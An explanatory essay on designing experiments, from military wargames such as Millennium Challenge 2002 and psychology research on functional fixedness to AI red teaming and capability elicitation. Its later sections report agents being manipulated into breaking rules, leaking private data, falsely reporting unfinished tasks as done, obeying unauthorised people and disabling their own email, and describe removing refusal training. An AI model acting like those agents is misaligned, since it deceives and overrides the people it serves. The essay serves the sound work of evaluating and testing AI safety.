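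A hypothesis test starts from a definite claim and tries to disprove it. One experiment examined the claim that officers would understand a situation better from specially tailored displays than from standard military maps. The experimenters used the same information for both displays, chose officers with at least ten years' service, and limited their viewing time. They set out to reject the opposite claim, that the displays made no difference, and the results allowed them to reject it.

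A demonstration shows people something its organisers already know to be true, like a chemistry experiment at school. The organisers choose a scenario in which the equipment will do well. This is a respectable way to persuade sceptical officers, but it can raise false hopes. Alberts and Hayes mention systems that worked in a demonstration and then failed elsewhere because nobody had adapted them to the new setting.

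Discovery needs a loose design and very close observation. In an early trial of ideas for future joint operations, the players reorganised themselves during the event, and the organisers reported this as a major finding. But the organisers had no way to record the changes, so later researchers had nothing precise to test.

The handbook also warns against just adding a new technology to an existing organisation, because people who keep their old procedures will miss much of its value. This is in slight tension with the Marine battalion example, where a familiar exercise made the comparison possible. The best compromise is probably to keep the task the same and let participants change how they do it.

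A discovery experiment seldom has enough trials or control to show cause and effect. A battalion, for example, might do well because it has a good commander. The experiment should produce a hypothesis that other people can criticise, try in different conditions and test against a baseline. It is ready to be demonstrated to the people who will pay for it only after that work is done. Alberts and Hayes call this sequence a campaign. Many discoveries are dropped along the way, and some lead researchers to run another discovery experiment.

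Richard Kass's *The Logic of Warfighting Experiments* (2006) gives four requirements for a valid experiment. Participants must be able to use the new equipment or method, and the experimenter must be able to detect a change, isolate its cause, and relate the result to real operations. The first requirement applies fully to discovery, because people can't find uses for equipment that doesn't work. In a typical discovery experiment, the experimenter can detect a change only if people know what normally happens, as they did at Twentynine Palms, and can't isolate its cause because too many things vary at once. Whether the result can be related to real operations depends on how realistic the setting was.

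### Flour bags and tricycles

Almost every exercise contains some make-believe. In *Wotan's Workshop*, a study of military experiments before the Second World War, McCue (2002) calls anything that stands in for the real thing a "surrogate". Soldiers throw bags of flour instead of real grenades, for safety. An army that has no tanks yet may practise with cars to start learning how to use tanks. The single aeroplane that "destroyed" the Gatun Spillway in 1923 was a surrogate for a whole air group.

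McCue calls all the differences between an exercise and real combat "artificialities". He thinks an experimenter should worry less about removing them than about whether they lead to a wrong conclusion. He defines an experiment as having an event that can turn out in more than one way, a question with more than one answer, and a rule, normally written beforehand, that says which outcome means which answer. In a litmus test, for example, the paper can turn red or blue, and the rule is that red means acid and blue means alkali (McCue reverses the colours). He calls an exercise a demonstration if the event can turn out in only one way, and an exploration if people decide what the outcome means only afterwards. Most of what Alberts and Hayes call discovery experiments would be explorations by this definition, which McCue considers valuable but does not regard as experiments.

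An exercise's realism is a poor guide to whether its artificial features matter. During the Second World War, a US Navy school for fighter direction officers, who guide fighters towards enemy aircraft, used tricycles to represent aeroplanes, yet it produced new knowledge about fighter direction as well as trained officers. General William Mitchell's trial of bombing against ships used real aircraft and a real ship, but McCue suspects that one or two artificial conditions led people to the wrong conclusion. He recommends having a theory of what matters. Fighter direction depends largely on which aircraft are where, their headings and their speeds, and tricycles can represent these reasonably well.

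By definition, the rule cannot cover an outcome that nobody foresaw. McCue calls a welcome surprise of this kind serendipity, and takes it as a sign that something is wrong with the theory behind the experiment. His examples include the discovery of the atomic nucleus and the fuel shortage in Fleet Problem IX. He thinks such surprises are common in military experiments because military theories are weak, but that it would be a mistake to do something merely in the hope of one. This is a fair warning against aimless activity, but the Marines with their satellite receivers were also hoping to learn something unexpected, and they had chosen a setting where they were likely to notice it.

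### Nineteen ships in ten minutes

Millennium Challenge ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. The National Security Archive (2024), which campaigns for the release of government records, puts the cost at $250 million. Congress had required the experiment to use both live forces and computer simulation. According to the organisers' press briefing that September, Kernan and Cash's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), they linked 42 computer models and set out to examine 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from the individual services.

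The main concept was "rapid decisive operations", in which American forces would use a detailed study of the enemy to win quickly, combining military force with diplomacy, information and other kinds of national power. Joint Forces Command was developing the concept and also ran the experiment. The scenario was set in 2007. The American side, Blue, faced a Red force commanded by a rogue general in a Persian Gulf country who held several disputed islands.

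Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the Red commander. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the journalist Nate Jones recalls that General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had publicly promised "free play" and the opportunity for Van Riper to win. The official documents were less clear. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) quotes one document in which the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" the main concept, and another that refers to exploring it.

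Blue sent Red a list of demands that expired on 27 July. Van Riper had twice tried and failed to open talks, and early that morning a second group of American landing ships passed through the strait. He decided his only option was to strike first. Knowing that Blue could intercept his communications, he had sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. Missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft keeping radio silence overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Within ten minutes, according to Jones, they had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

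Blue had a written warning about this method of combined attack, so the attack was not strictly unanticipated, but Blue seems to have been unprepared for it. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary of 15 July, which included the assessment that Red was training to hit an important American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons at almost the same moment.

A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare assessed the losses, but the experiment's control group, which acted as umpire, overruled him. It decided that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or landing ship, and returned the others to play. Van Riper says the control group arrived at these figures by asking how few ships Blue needed to continue.

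Red's freedom shrank quickly after that. On 29 July, five days into the event, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One order was for Red's air defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and attack them. If that failed, the controllers would turn the units off. A few days later, Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, so the control group told Red to write a surrender for two of them. Blue also failed to find the Red general in the computer models, so the controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until 9 August, when a Blue raid killed him as planned. By then Van Riper had stepped down as commander, though he stayed on as an adviser.

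### Why the organisers intervened

Kernan countered that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours, and the whole event had to fit into about 17 days because many of the forces had real operations to go to. Blue therefore had to land on schedule or send the troops home without landing, whereas in a real war it could have waited for better conditions.

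He also argued that the sinking was partly an accident of the software. The live ships had to stay in authorised training lanes close to the shore, and the models moved the simulated fleet to match. The Navy would normally have fought from well over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because these had begun firing at civilian aircraft and shipping. Kernan admitted that nobody had noticed the problem with the fleet's position until Red attacked.

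These are serious objections to the result, and Van Riper's report answers part of them. Blue's simulated missiles had been unable to shoot down weapons launched from aircraft, so he recounted without any of those hits, and Blue lost only one ship fewer. But his recount did not correct for the ships' positions, which should have been over the horizon. "Nineteen ships in ten minutes" is therefore a bad estimate of what would have happened at sea. It was still a good hypothesis, and the obvious next step was to rerun the attack in the simulation with the ships in their proper places and their defences working. Kernan told reporters that the great advantage of simulation was that you could stop, reset and repeat. Instead, the command refloated the ships and restricted Red's tactics.

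Refloating the fleet was justified because the live troops had to stay on schedule. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, told Jones that the live part of the event could not have gone ahead realistically otherwise. Some of the scripting is also easier to defend than Van Riper allows. For example, the organisers wanted to know whether a commander could plan a landing while flying across the country, in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders. A scripted enemy could supply the problems needed to test this, but beating that enemy would not show that Blue's concept could defeat a real one.

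Kernan denied that anyone had decided the conclusions beforehand, and his later recommendations partly support him, because he put forward only two of the four main concepts for approval. He held back effects-based operations, the plan to combine all the kinds of national power, which he said "ain't ready yet".

The central mistake was using one event for both discovery and validation. Red's attack was the most valuable thing that happened for discovery, and the right response for that purpose was to stop and study it. But the organisers were also trying to validate a concept on a fixed timetable with live troops, which meant setting the attack aside and continuing. They could not do both, and they had aircraft waiting. Alberts and Hayes had described Millennium Challenge as too large and complex to show which of its many innovations caused which effects, so it was badly suited to validation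 as well.

Much of what the exercise discovered was lost. According to Jones, the 752-page official report describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's own report stayed secret until 2024, eleven years after Jones asked for it. After Fleet Problem IX, by contrast, the fleet's commander put the warning in his own report.

### Improv

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, started a programme called Improv to find uses that its own staff had not thought of. It invited engineers, scientists and skilled hobbyists to turn products that anyone could buy into a threat to American forces. DARPA planned to fund the best proposals in stages. People with a promising idea would first study whether it was feasible, some would then build a prototype, and the military would assess the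 most successful prototypes.

This design avoids the worst problem of Millennium Challenge because each step has its own purpose. The open invitation collects ideas, and the prototype shows whether an idea works at all, so an entrant can succeed without forcing anyone to abandon a landing. Entrants also work with real products, which leaves less reason to dispute the surrogates than there was with Blue's simulated fleet.

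The public record describes Improv's design much better than its results. DARPA does not appear to have published a full account of the proposals, the prototypes or how they performed. There are good reasons to keep instructions for a working attack secret, but without even a count of the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Improv found many new threats, a few, or mostly variations on threats the military already worried about. They would also need a dated list of what DARPA expected before the first proposal arrived.

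### The knowledge a game produces

Robert Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's war gaming department, argued that people learn from a game whether or not anyone intends them to. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017) quotes his view that the important question is whether that knowledge is "valid and useful". Players remember a vivid defeat even if it came from a flaw in the rules. An officer who watched Blue's carrier sink in Millennium Challenge could have concluded, without sound evidence, that carriers were finished in the Persian Gulf or, after the second attempt, that they were safe there.

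A game produces conditional knowledge, showing that events could go a certain way given its rules, situation and players. Rubel resisted the conclusion that a more detailed game must predict better, which he said would leave people running only elaborate and expensive games. Millennium Challenge supports him, since the fleet was still in the wrong place despite the exercise's 42 models. *Beyond the Black Box* (Mobley, 1987) compares a game to "synthetic history", a plausible chain of events that people can study much as historians study real ones. One game cannot supply the probability of an outcome, just as a historian would not calculate the probability of a war from a single war.

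Murphy argues, against the common view, that games can test hypotheses as well as suggest them. He is right in principle. A small game that different teams play many times, with one thing changed between versions, can provide evidence about the effect of that change. A single game can also refute a sweeping claim if its rules are sound. For example, if planners say that no enemy could get through a fleet's defences and an enemy does, that counts against their claim. The argument about Blue's ships was about whether the rules were sound. Most large games, though, run only once, with one set of players and dozens of things changing together.

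People with an interest in the outcome can distort even a well-designed game. Stephen Downes-Martin (2014), who also worked at the Naval War College, mainly blames what he calls the "three witches of war gaming": the sponsor who pays for the game, the game designer's own boss, and the players. A sponsor may want support for a decision already made, a boss may want to keep the sponsor happy, and players may protect their reputations or their part of the organisation. Rubel thought that one tacit purpose of the US armed services' large annual games was to win support for an idea. In the introduction to his collected papers, *Writing to Think* (2014), he says that Newport could run games for the right reasons, but that this was much harder elsewhere.

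Players can also distort a game by trying too hard to win. McCue thinks some bending of the rules may be healthy in an exercise but can ruin an experiment. Kernan hinted at something similar when he said that Van Riper knew exactly when the organisers would have to do certain things. An opponent who exploits the timetable of an exercise has found a weakness in the exercise, and the real enemy might never have the same opportunity. But Kernan had also said that Van Riper didn't know about some of the scheduling constraints, so it isn't clear how far this criticism applies to him.

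### Signs that someone steered an exercise

Refloating ships does not by itself show that someone steered an exercise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compared the dispute over Millennium Challenge with the Japanese game before Midway, but a reset does little harm if the organisers record the first result and let the opponent try again. The analysis plan for Millennium Challenge is more revealing, because it defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept and did not include abandoning the concept as a possibility.

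It also matters which side the rulings favour, because umpires' honest mistakes should sometimes help each side. At Millennium Challenge, the organisers repeatedly changed the rules for night operations in the first days, and under the 29 July version Blue could start a fight on land but Red could not. Blue also fired 67 more interceptor missiles of one type than the Navy expected to have, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper argued that nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence, and his argument on this point is very hard to rebut.

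A ruling deserves suspicion when the reasons for it keep changing. Van Riper wanted to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director first refused because this did not fit the Red general's personality, although Van Riper says the official character description clearly allowed it. Three days later, the stated reason was that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. In September, Kernan explained that the troops and aircraft could not wait for the contamination to clear. This last reason is a good one, and giving it at the start would have prevented a lot of suspicion.

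Organisers may also credit a concept with a result it did not produce. Blue's commander praised a planned raid as evidence that the new method of studying the enemy worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the raid had come directly from the control group, and staff later worked backwards to connect it to the method's database. To check for this, a reader can ask where the winning side got each important piece of information, and whether anyone recorded that at the time.

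Readers cannot check any of this if a report gives only the umpires' final rulings and omits the results that the rules or models first produced, or if the sponsor wrote the entire report. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) uses Millennium Challenge, in which Anderson served on the Red team, to teach students how not to run a game. Van Riper's account is no more neutral than Kernan's, but readers can compare the two ruling by ruling.

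Steering is hardest to detect when it happens before play begins. In the scenario, Blue's forces moved into the Gulf for 17 days before Millennium Challenge began, while the organisers barred Red from interfering. Red had planned to lay mines and fire missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. The exercise opened with the fleet already in place, so no umpire had to overrule those attacks.

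## Choosing and briefing the people who search

Organisers influence an exercise before it starts, because they choose the participants and tell them what to look for. Capable people can miss an unusual use, as naval officers did while they thought of aircraft carriers as support for battleships. Psychologists have used small puzzles to study this kind of oversight for decades. AI companies face the same problem when they recruit a red team and write its brief.

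### How a familiar use hides another

In the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, people get a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn. The best answer is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Duncker gave some people the tacks inside the box and others the tacks and box separately. According to German and Defeyter's *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000), people who saw the full box were slower and less likely to use it as a shelf. Duncker called this functional fixedness, meaning that knowing an object's usual purpose keeps people from seeing other uses for it.

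German and Defeyter ran a version with sixty children, who had to help a toy bear reach a high shelf. The building blocks were enough only if the child turned a box over and built on top of it. Half the children first saw the box holding the other objects, and half saw those objects beside it. Among the seven-year-olds, 40% used the box when it had held the objects and 89% when it had been empty. Those who succeeded took an average of 115 seconds when it had held the objects and 29 seconds when it had been empty. The five-year-olds were about equally quick either way, apparently because they had a looser idea of what a box is for. There were only ten children in each group, but a follow-up with a hundred children showed an even clearer pattern, with 18% and 89% of seven-year-olds using the box.

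Small changes in presentation can also weaken the effect. Frank and Ramscar (2003), in *How do Presentation and Context Influence Representation for Functional Fixedness Tasks?*, gave 68 Stanford students a written version of the candle problem. Of those who read the plain text, 23% found the best answer. When the researchers underlined phrases such as "box of tacks", 55% found it, and when they underlined each noun separately, 47% did. The groups were small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the students had received no teaching or hint about the box.

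People can also become fixed on a method. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people had to measure 100 units of water using jars that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After people had practised on five problems with the same solution, Luchins gave them problems that also had a much shorter solution, such as getting 18 units from jars of 15, 39 and 3. Most people who had practised still used the long method, while nearly everyone who had not practised filled the 15-unit and 3-unit jars. When Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half found the simplest solution.

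When Luchins told one group of schoolchildren that he was timing them and that their marks depended on the result, 98% stuck to the long method, compared with 70% of children who were not put under pressure.

David Jansson and Steven Smith's 1991 experiment is the closest to writing a brief. They asked student designers for as many ideas as possible for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students were shown a picture of an existing design, and they tended to copy its features, including its faults. They produced about as many designs as the others, so counting ideas would not have revealed the effect.

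Later experiments on examples have had mixed results, and an example can sometimes inspire people. But some evidence suggests that a warning helps designers, as it helped Luchins's participants. Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius, in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave twelve teams of master's students the same three problems. Teams that had learned about fixation beforehand copied fewer features than the control teams. A short explanation of fixation would take very little of a red team's time.

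### Describing the parts without naming their use

Tony McCaffrey, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, developed a more systematic remedy called the generic-parts technique. The user breaks an object into parts and asks whether each part can be broken down further and whether its description implies a use. If the description implies a use, the user replaces it with one based on the part's material and shape.

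*Stumped by a Problem?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains the technique with a puzzle in which someone has to join two steel rings using only a candle and a match. Melted wax is too weak to hold them. The word "wick" suggests burning, but a wick is string, which can tie the rings together.

McCaffrey tested the technique on eight puzzles. His paper *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* reports that people he had trained solved 67% more of them than an untrained control group. The trained group solved more than 80% of the puzzles, so the control group must have solved about half. This is a large effect, but the puzzles were chosen because a familiar use gets in the way of solving them.

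The technique did worse when people had no particular problem to solve. In *Effectiveness of generic-parts technique in idea generation*, Akao, Yamakawa and Kiyokawa asked 94 undergraduates for unusual uses of an umbrella, and those who had learned the technique thought of fewer uses than the control group. The two results are compatible, because someone who needs to join two rings will recognise string as useful, but someone with no goal may only produce a careful description of an umbrella. A red team looking for unlisted dangers of AI is in some ways closer to the students with the umbrella than to someone joining two rings.

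McCaffrey also examined 1,001 historic inventions and found an overlooked feature or function behind every one. This is weaker evidence than his experiment because he looked only at successes, and once an invention exists, it is usually easy to find something about it that people had overlooked.

For an AI model, the technique would mean avoiding names such as "coding assistant" or "customer-service agent", which suggest a use as "wick" does. A plainer description would be that the model accepts text, pictures and sound, produces text, speech and computer code, and can run programs and send messages. The umbrella experiment suggests giving the red team goals too, such as making money dishonestly, finding someone who is hiding or stopping an office from working. These goals don't specify which of the model's abilities to use.

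### From puzzles to expert evaluators

These experiments show that people can miss a use for something because they think of it as belonging to a familiar category, even when they have everything they need to see that use. They don't show how often this happens to professional red teams. The participants were mostly students or children, and they worked for minutes rather than weeks. They also knew that each puzzle had an answer, whereas an evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

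Expertise does not reliably protect people from fixating on examples or familiar methods. Engineering academics who teach design have also copied features from an example, and were only partly aware of doing so. A review, *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, mentions evidence that skill in algebra can hinder people on arithmetic problems that need a fresh approach.

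Other evidence suggests that functional fixedness matters less than the classic puzzles imply. In *Functional fixedness in tool use*, Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues (2018) gave 153 students six mechanical puzzles, each with a choice of three tools. Some students had first learned an unhelpful use for the tools, which held them back on the simple puzzles but not on the harder ones. This is presumably because people get stuck on hard puzzles for many other reasons. Finding a dangerous use of an AI model is often hard too, and a team may fail because it lacks skill or time.

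Munoz-Rubke and colleagues also found that students with a better intuitive grasp of physics were less prone to fixedness, while scores on a creativity test made no difference. This is not enough to justify a hiring policy, but it is some reason to prefer people who understand how a system works over people who are merely good at brainstorming.

### A question the experts had not considered

In 2021 a conference supported by the Swiss government invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to speak about how AI for finding medicines could be misused. The conference series brings scientists and disarmament specialists together to discuss new technologies that may affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the company had spent years using computers to find useful drugs and avoid harmful ones. They later wrote that they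 had never considered that their work could be misused, even though some of it had been on Ebola and on substances that damage nerves.

To prepare the talk, they ran a short trial on their own computers and found that their software could propose substances it predicted to be extremely dangerous. The results alarmed them, and they then wrote a paper with Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, and a Swiss specialist. The university's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for their field.

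The trial produced only predictions. The researchers did not make any of the substances or check whether anyone could. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software could suggest candidates, but much weaker evidence that it would help someone build a weapon. The use was also new mainly to the company, since the organisers must already have suspected something similar to ask about it. Nobody has published how many speakers received similar invitations and found nothing.

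Even so, the case shows why it helps to combine insiders and outsiders. The disarmament specialists raised a question that the company had never asked, but they needed the company's software and skill to investigate it. A conference of outsiders alone would probably have produced only a general worry. Thomas Schelling's argument that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them applies well here, although the company learned of the missing item through a simple invitation rather than a game.

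### Specialists, generalists and outsiders

AI companies make similar choices when they recruit. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI plans a campaign with people from outside the company. Staff first decide which areas to test, based on what they expect the model to do and on problems with earlier models. They then recruit people with suitable knowledge, choose which versions of the model to give them, and write instructions.

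This order makes sense for testing known dangers, but it can limit the search to the fixed list before the work begins. A company that recruits biologists because biology is on its list will mostly learn about biology, even if it tells them to explore freely. To look beyond the list, it should reserve some places for people whose fields are not on it. A benefits lawyer, an insurance investigator or a prison officer knows how people abuse particular systems, but none would be an obvious choice for a team testing for weapons and hacking risks.

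Specialists are essential because someone has to recognise a dangerous answer. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to become harder as models improve, since testers will need to know more to tell a dangerous answer from one that just sounds convincing. Generalists can try more kinds of task, but they may not realise what they have found. A mixed team of three or four people working together seems better than a large pool in which the specialists never see what the generalists tried.

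Red-teamers testing speech in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that can listen and talk, found cases in which it unexpectedly answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues present this as a risk that red teaming uncovered. People already knew that AI could copy voices for fraud, so the surprise was that the model did it unprompted, which is quite far from ordinary misuse. OpenAI hasn't published a dated list of what it expected, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was strictly unanticipated.

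Microsoft has a permanent internal team, which can apply what it learns from one product to the next. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. In one case, the team combined a language model with software for recognising and producing speech to see whether the combined system could run a scam by itself.

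The team had chosen to investigate scams, so this was a deliberate test of a suspected use. In another case, team members found an old security flaw in an outdated component of an AI product that processed video. Most people would not call that an AI risk, but the team's remit included ordinary security. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count the finds that fell outside the brief for each product, so their work on a hundred products offers good practical advice but does not show how often such finds occur.

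An internal team may also find it awkward to tell colleagues that their product isn't ready. Outsiders have less reason to protect a launch, although a company that pays them and decides whether to invite them back still has some influence over them. One way to limit that influence is to let outsiders publish their findings after a fixed delay, with dangerous details removed.

### Time, pay and access

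The largest early public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden number or make a false claim.

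This format gave many people their first experience of testing a model, but it was badly suited to discovering uses that nobody had listed in advance. Participants scored points for the set challenges, so someone who noticed something else had good reason to ignore it. Fifty minutes is also very little time to learn how a model behaves and then think of a new use for it. Luchins's results suggest that time pressure and scoring might make people even more likely to stay with the first method that works.

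The organisers did learn something that was not among the 21 challenges. Many successful attempts looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or accepting a false premise in conversation, so it could be hard to tell an attacker from an innocent user. Researchers found this by reading the conversations afterwards, much as Captain Van Auken made his discovery in the Navy's 1933 game by examining the fleet after the battle.

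Newer contests offer more time and money, but most still pay entrants to hit a fixed target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to make AI agents break their own rules. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending an email or buying something. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

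Those numbers are strong evidence that the agents were easy to manipulate. But the organisers had defined success for each scenario, so the total doesn't count uses they hadn't listed. Beyond the individual break-ins, the main finding was that larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate.

Pay affects what people look for. A prize for each success encourages entrants to repeat a trick that works, while a prize for novelty encourages them to describe an old trick as new. Paying by the hour is probably best for open-ended work, with a modest bonus that judges award after checking the findings. Hourly pay also lets people spend two days on an idea that comes to nothing.

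The access testers are given matters at least as much. Red-teamers who use only the public version of a model will mostly learn whether its safeguards work. A version with fewer safeguards can reveal abilities that the finished product would hide, and testers who have tools and can try repeatedly can discover uses that aren't possible in a chat window. Companies have reasons to restrict such access, including the risk that a tester will leak something harmful. They can reduce this risk by having testers work on company machines. They should also record which restrictions they imposed.

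### What happened when the brief was looser

In October 2024 a few dozen researchers tested several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, using a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government didn't publish the resulting report. According to Will Knight's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025), in two days the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. They also found that some of the framework's categories were too poorly defined to be useful.

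The problem with the categories is the more interesting result, because the teams were asked to use the list and instead showed where it was deficient. The figure of 139 is harder to interpret, because a new way to produce a harm already on the list, such as asking in a different language, is not a new kind of harm.

OpenAI came closer to an open brief in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download. Entrants could work on their own computers and alter the set-up as they wished, so most of the usual limits on access did not apply. But the invitation also suggested topics, including deception, sabotage and the misuse of tools. Examples make an open invitation easier to understand, and they may also keep entrants close to what they are shown, as Jansson and Smith's pictures did with student designers. The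 organisers could have tested this by showing the topics to only half the entrants. Because the brief covered any new flaw, every valid entry would fall within it, so the useful count would be the entries outside the suggested topics.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. The researchers could act as ordinary users or as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases in detail. Agents disclosed private information, reported finishing tasks they had not finished and obeyed people who had no authority over them. In one case, an agent trying to keep a stranger's secret disabled its own email system.

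That agent might well have scored well on a fixed test for leaking secrets. The researchers saw the failure because they could follow the consequences of a request through a working system. The exercise had no fixed list of harms, so counting the finds outside the brief makes little sense. The eleven cases are also a selection, and most are kinds of failure that security researchers already knew about. The exercise is good evidence that free exploration finds odd combinations of known weaknesses, but it had no comparison group that worked from a list.

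### The complaint that red teaming is ill-defined

Red-teaming exercises vary so much that some researchers doubt whether the term is useful. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared published exercises and found that they differed in their purpose, the system tested, the people and resources involved, and what happened afterwards. They warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that changes little.

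The complaint is justified when a company announces only that experts "red-teamed" a model. The experts may have had one afternoon with a chatbot or three months with the safeguards removed. They may also have found a serious problem, and the company may have released the model anyway.

Defenders of red teaming can reply that a vague term does not make every exercise vague. Microsoft's team, for example, uses a standard form to record the system, the type of attacker, the method, the weakness and the possible harm. Requiring a single detailed procedure for every exercise would also hinder discovery, which needs some freedom. Feffer and colleagues themselves accept red teaming as a valuable broad idea and propose questions that each exercise should answer. The defenders' reply holds only if organisers publish such answers. At a minimum, organisers should state who took part, what instructions,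 time and access they had, and what the company changed as a result.

### A fair comparison of two briefs

Neither the puzzles nor the exercises show whether an open brief is better than a list. An organisation could test this directly with 24 people in six teams of four (a hypothetical design). Each team would have a security specialist, someone from another profession, an experienced user of AI models and a generalist. The organisers would draw lots to decide which three teams get a list.

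All six teams receive the same plain description of what the model can take in, produce and act on, and the same request to report anything that could cause serious harm. Three of them also receive a dated list of risk categories, with a note that they may report dangers outside it. Without the note, these three teams would be barred from reporting the dangers the organisers want to count. Every team has two weeks and the same model, tools and hourly pay.

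Afterwards, an editor rewrites the reports in a standard form, because a team that had the list may use its wording and reveal which brief it had. Two coders who do not know which brief each team had then decide separately whether the list covers each find. They also combine versions of the same idea within a team, so that ten variants of one scam count once. Someone must check that each find is real before it is counted.

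Suppose the teams with the open brief have 4, 5 and 7 valid finds outside the list, and the others have 1, 2 and 3. If the brief made no difference, the three highest scorers were as likely as any other three teams to have received the open one. There are twenty ways to choose three teams from six, so the probability that all three highest scorers had the open brief by luck is one in twenty, or 5%.

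That is the strongest evidence a single run of this comparison can provide, however large the gap between the scores. A result such as 6, 4 and 2 against 3, 1 and 1 would be weaker, because the open-brief teams would have a total at least that high in two of the twenty possible draws, a probability of 10%. The organisers should treat either result as a reason to repeat the trial with 24 new people and a different model. If the open-brief teams took the top three places both times, luck would be a poor explanation, because the probability of it producing that result is one in 400.

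A higher count of finds outside the list would not be enough to recommend open briefs. Specialists who don't know the teams' instructions should also rate how serious each find is, because seven trivial finds may matter less than one new method of fraud. The organisers need to count finds inside the list too, since a team that explores widely may miss a serious cyber risk that the other teams found on the first day. The result would support open briefs if the teams using them repeatedly produced more serious finds outside the list. If those teams also missed many of the listed dangers, the organisers should use both kinds of team. If the two groups did equally well, the organisers could keep the list and spend the money on more time or better access.

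## Setting up the model so that its abilities can show

A red team with a good brief can still underrate a model that refuses half of the team's requests or can't run programs. The team sees only what the model can do with the prompts, tools and time it is given, and an attacker may later have better prompts and tools or more time. Organisers therefore have to prepare the model as carefully as they choose the people.

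### Why a score is a lower bound

Suppose a tester gives a model forty hacking challenges (the numbers are again invented). The model solves five in a plain chat window, twelve with a command line, and nineteen with a command line and four times as much time. The tester reports the best result, nineteen, so trying more set-ups can raise the reported score but never lower it. The model can solve at least nineteen challenges and might solve more under an untried set-up. If the company's alarm is set at twenty-five, a score of nineteen does not show that the model is below it.

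This argument holds only if the nineteen successes are real. The model may have memorised some solutions during training, or the grading software may have a bug. Luck is a subtler problem. METR (2024) found that results can vary a lot between runs with the same agent and prompt, so a tester who tries thirty set-ups once each and keeps the best will partly be selecting for luck. A tester can also tune a set-up so closely to the practice challenges that it works on nothing else. Testers usually address both problems by adjusting the set-up on one group of tasks and taking the score from another. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this split as standard practice.

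A set-up also has to be achievable, which depends on who is building it. A state could build a scaffold that takes six engineers half a year, but a lone fraudster could not. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and how much computing they can afford. A complete test result therefore includes the model, the task and the kind of user whose resources the testers tried to match.

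### Refusals, prompts and tools

Testers usually start by getting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses because it lacks most of the training that companies use to make their public models turn down dangerous requests. They need this version because a refusal on a hacking challenge doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. Using it takes testers little effort, but only the developer can supply it, and the developer has to guard it well. Anyone with the weights can get much the same result with a little further training, so refusals provide little protection once a model's weights are public.

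Prompts are the easiest thing to change. A few days of rewording can reveal that a model misunderstood the task, or stopped early because it treated the task as easy. But the prompt has to suit the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that a model's results with a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. Testers who want to compare two models fairly may therefore have to give them different prompts and judge the answers by the same standard.

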